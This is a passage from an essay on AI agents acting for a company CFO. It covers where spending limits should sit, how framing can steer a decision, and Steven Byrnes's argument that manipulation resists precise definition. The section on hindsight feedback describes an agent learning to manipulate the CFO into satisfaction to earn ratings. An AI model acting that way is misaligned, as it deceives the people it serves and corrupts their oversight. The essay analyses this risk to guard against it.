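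The CFO could also bypass the agent by emailing the supplier. A limit is harder to escape if it applies where the action takes place, such as in the company's payment system or the customer's bank account. An employer can impose such a limit on its staff, but private customers would have to choose it themselves, and they would need a way to change it that doesn't depend on their mood.

### Counsel and manipulation

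A question about what has changed also influences the answer. The agent can tell the CFO that the renewal adds $36,000 a year to the company's costs, or that it raises them by less than 0.01%. Both may be true, but they are likely to affect the CFO's answer differently.

A rule that allowed good advice and prohibited manipulation would help, but Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can define one precisely. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people call an action manipulated when they trace it back to someone else's will instead of the person's own. This treats a person's will as if it had no earlier causes, but wants are caused by things like hunger, upbringing and other people's advice. The better an AI can predict what will change someone's mind, the less sense it makes for the AI to treat that person's wants as independent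 of its own actions.

Byrnes considers several ways around this. A developer could compare what the person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but true information changes people's wants too. The developer could instead compare what she wants with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but isn't sure such reflection has a definite result and doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it. Or the AI could have no preference about what she ends up wanting. Byrnes objects that an AI can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether the person understands it, and that beliefs and desires are entangled.

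Byrnes's argument also exposes a weakness in hindsight feedback. He points out in a footnote that a brainwashed person would be happy, looking back, to have been brainwashed, so he thinks people should judge an interaction in advance. An agent trained on the CFO's later satisfaction could learn to ask better questions or to talk the CFO into being satisfied, and the ratings might look the same.

One reader disagreed that a definition is out of reach, arguing that any mind that breaks problems into smaller ones has to stop the part working on one goal from overwriting the others. If so, a general idea of non-manipulation may exist, even if nobody has written it down. Byrnes answers that people don't have such separate parts, but keep the larger goal in the back of their minds while they work on a smaller one.

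Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI systems that have long-term aims of their own, and he makes no claim about today's language models. His objection to an indifferent AI is also much weaker for a task as narrow as the renewal, because the agent has no difficult new idea to teach. It can aim to help the CFO understand the price without favoring signing or declining, and its developer can avoid rewarding it for either decision.

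The company can also measure the agent's influence without defining manipulation. It could randomly vary how the agent presents the same facts to managers who override a rule. If 20% of them withdraw the override after one version and 60% after another, the wording is determining many of their decisions. The experiment wouldn't show which version is fairer, but the company could ask the CFO to choose between them when no renewal is waiting.
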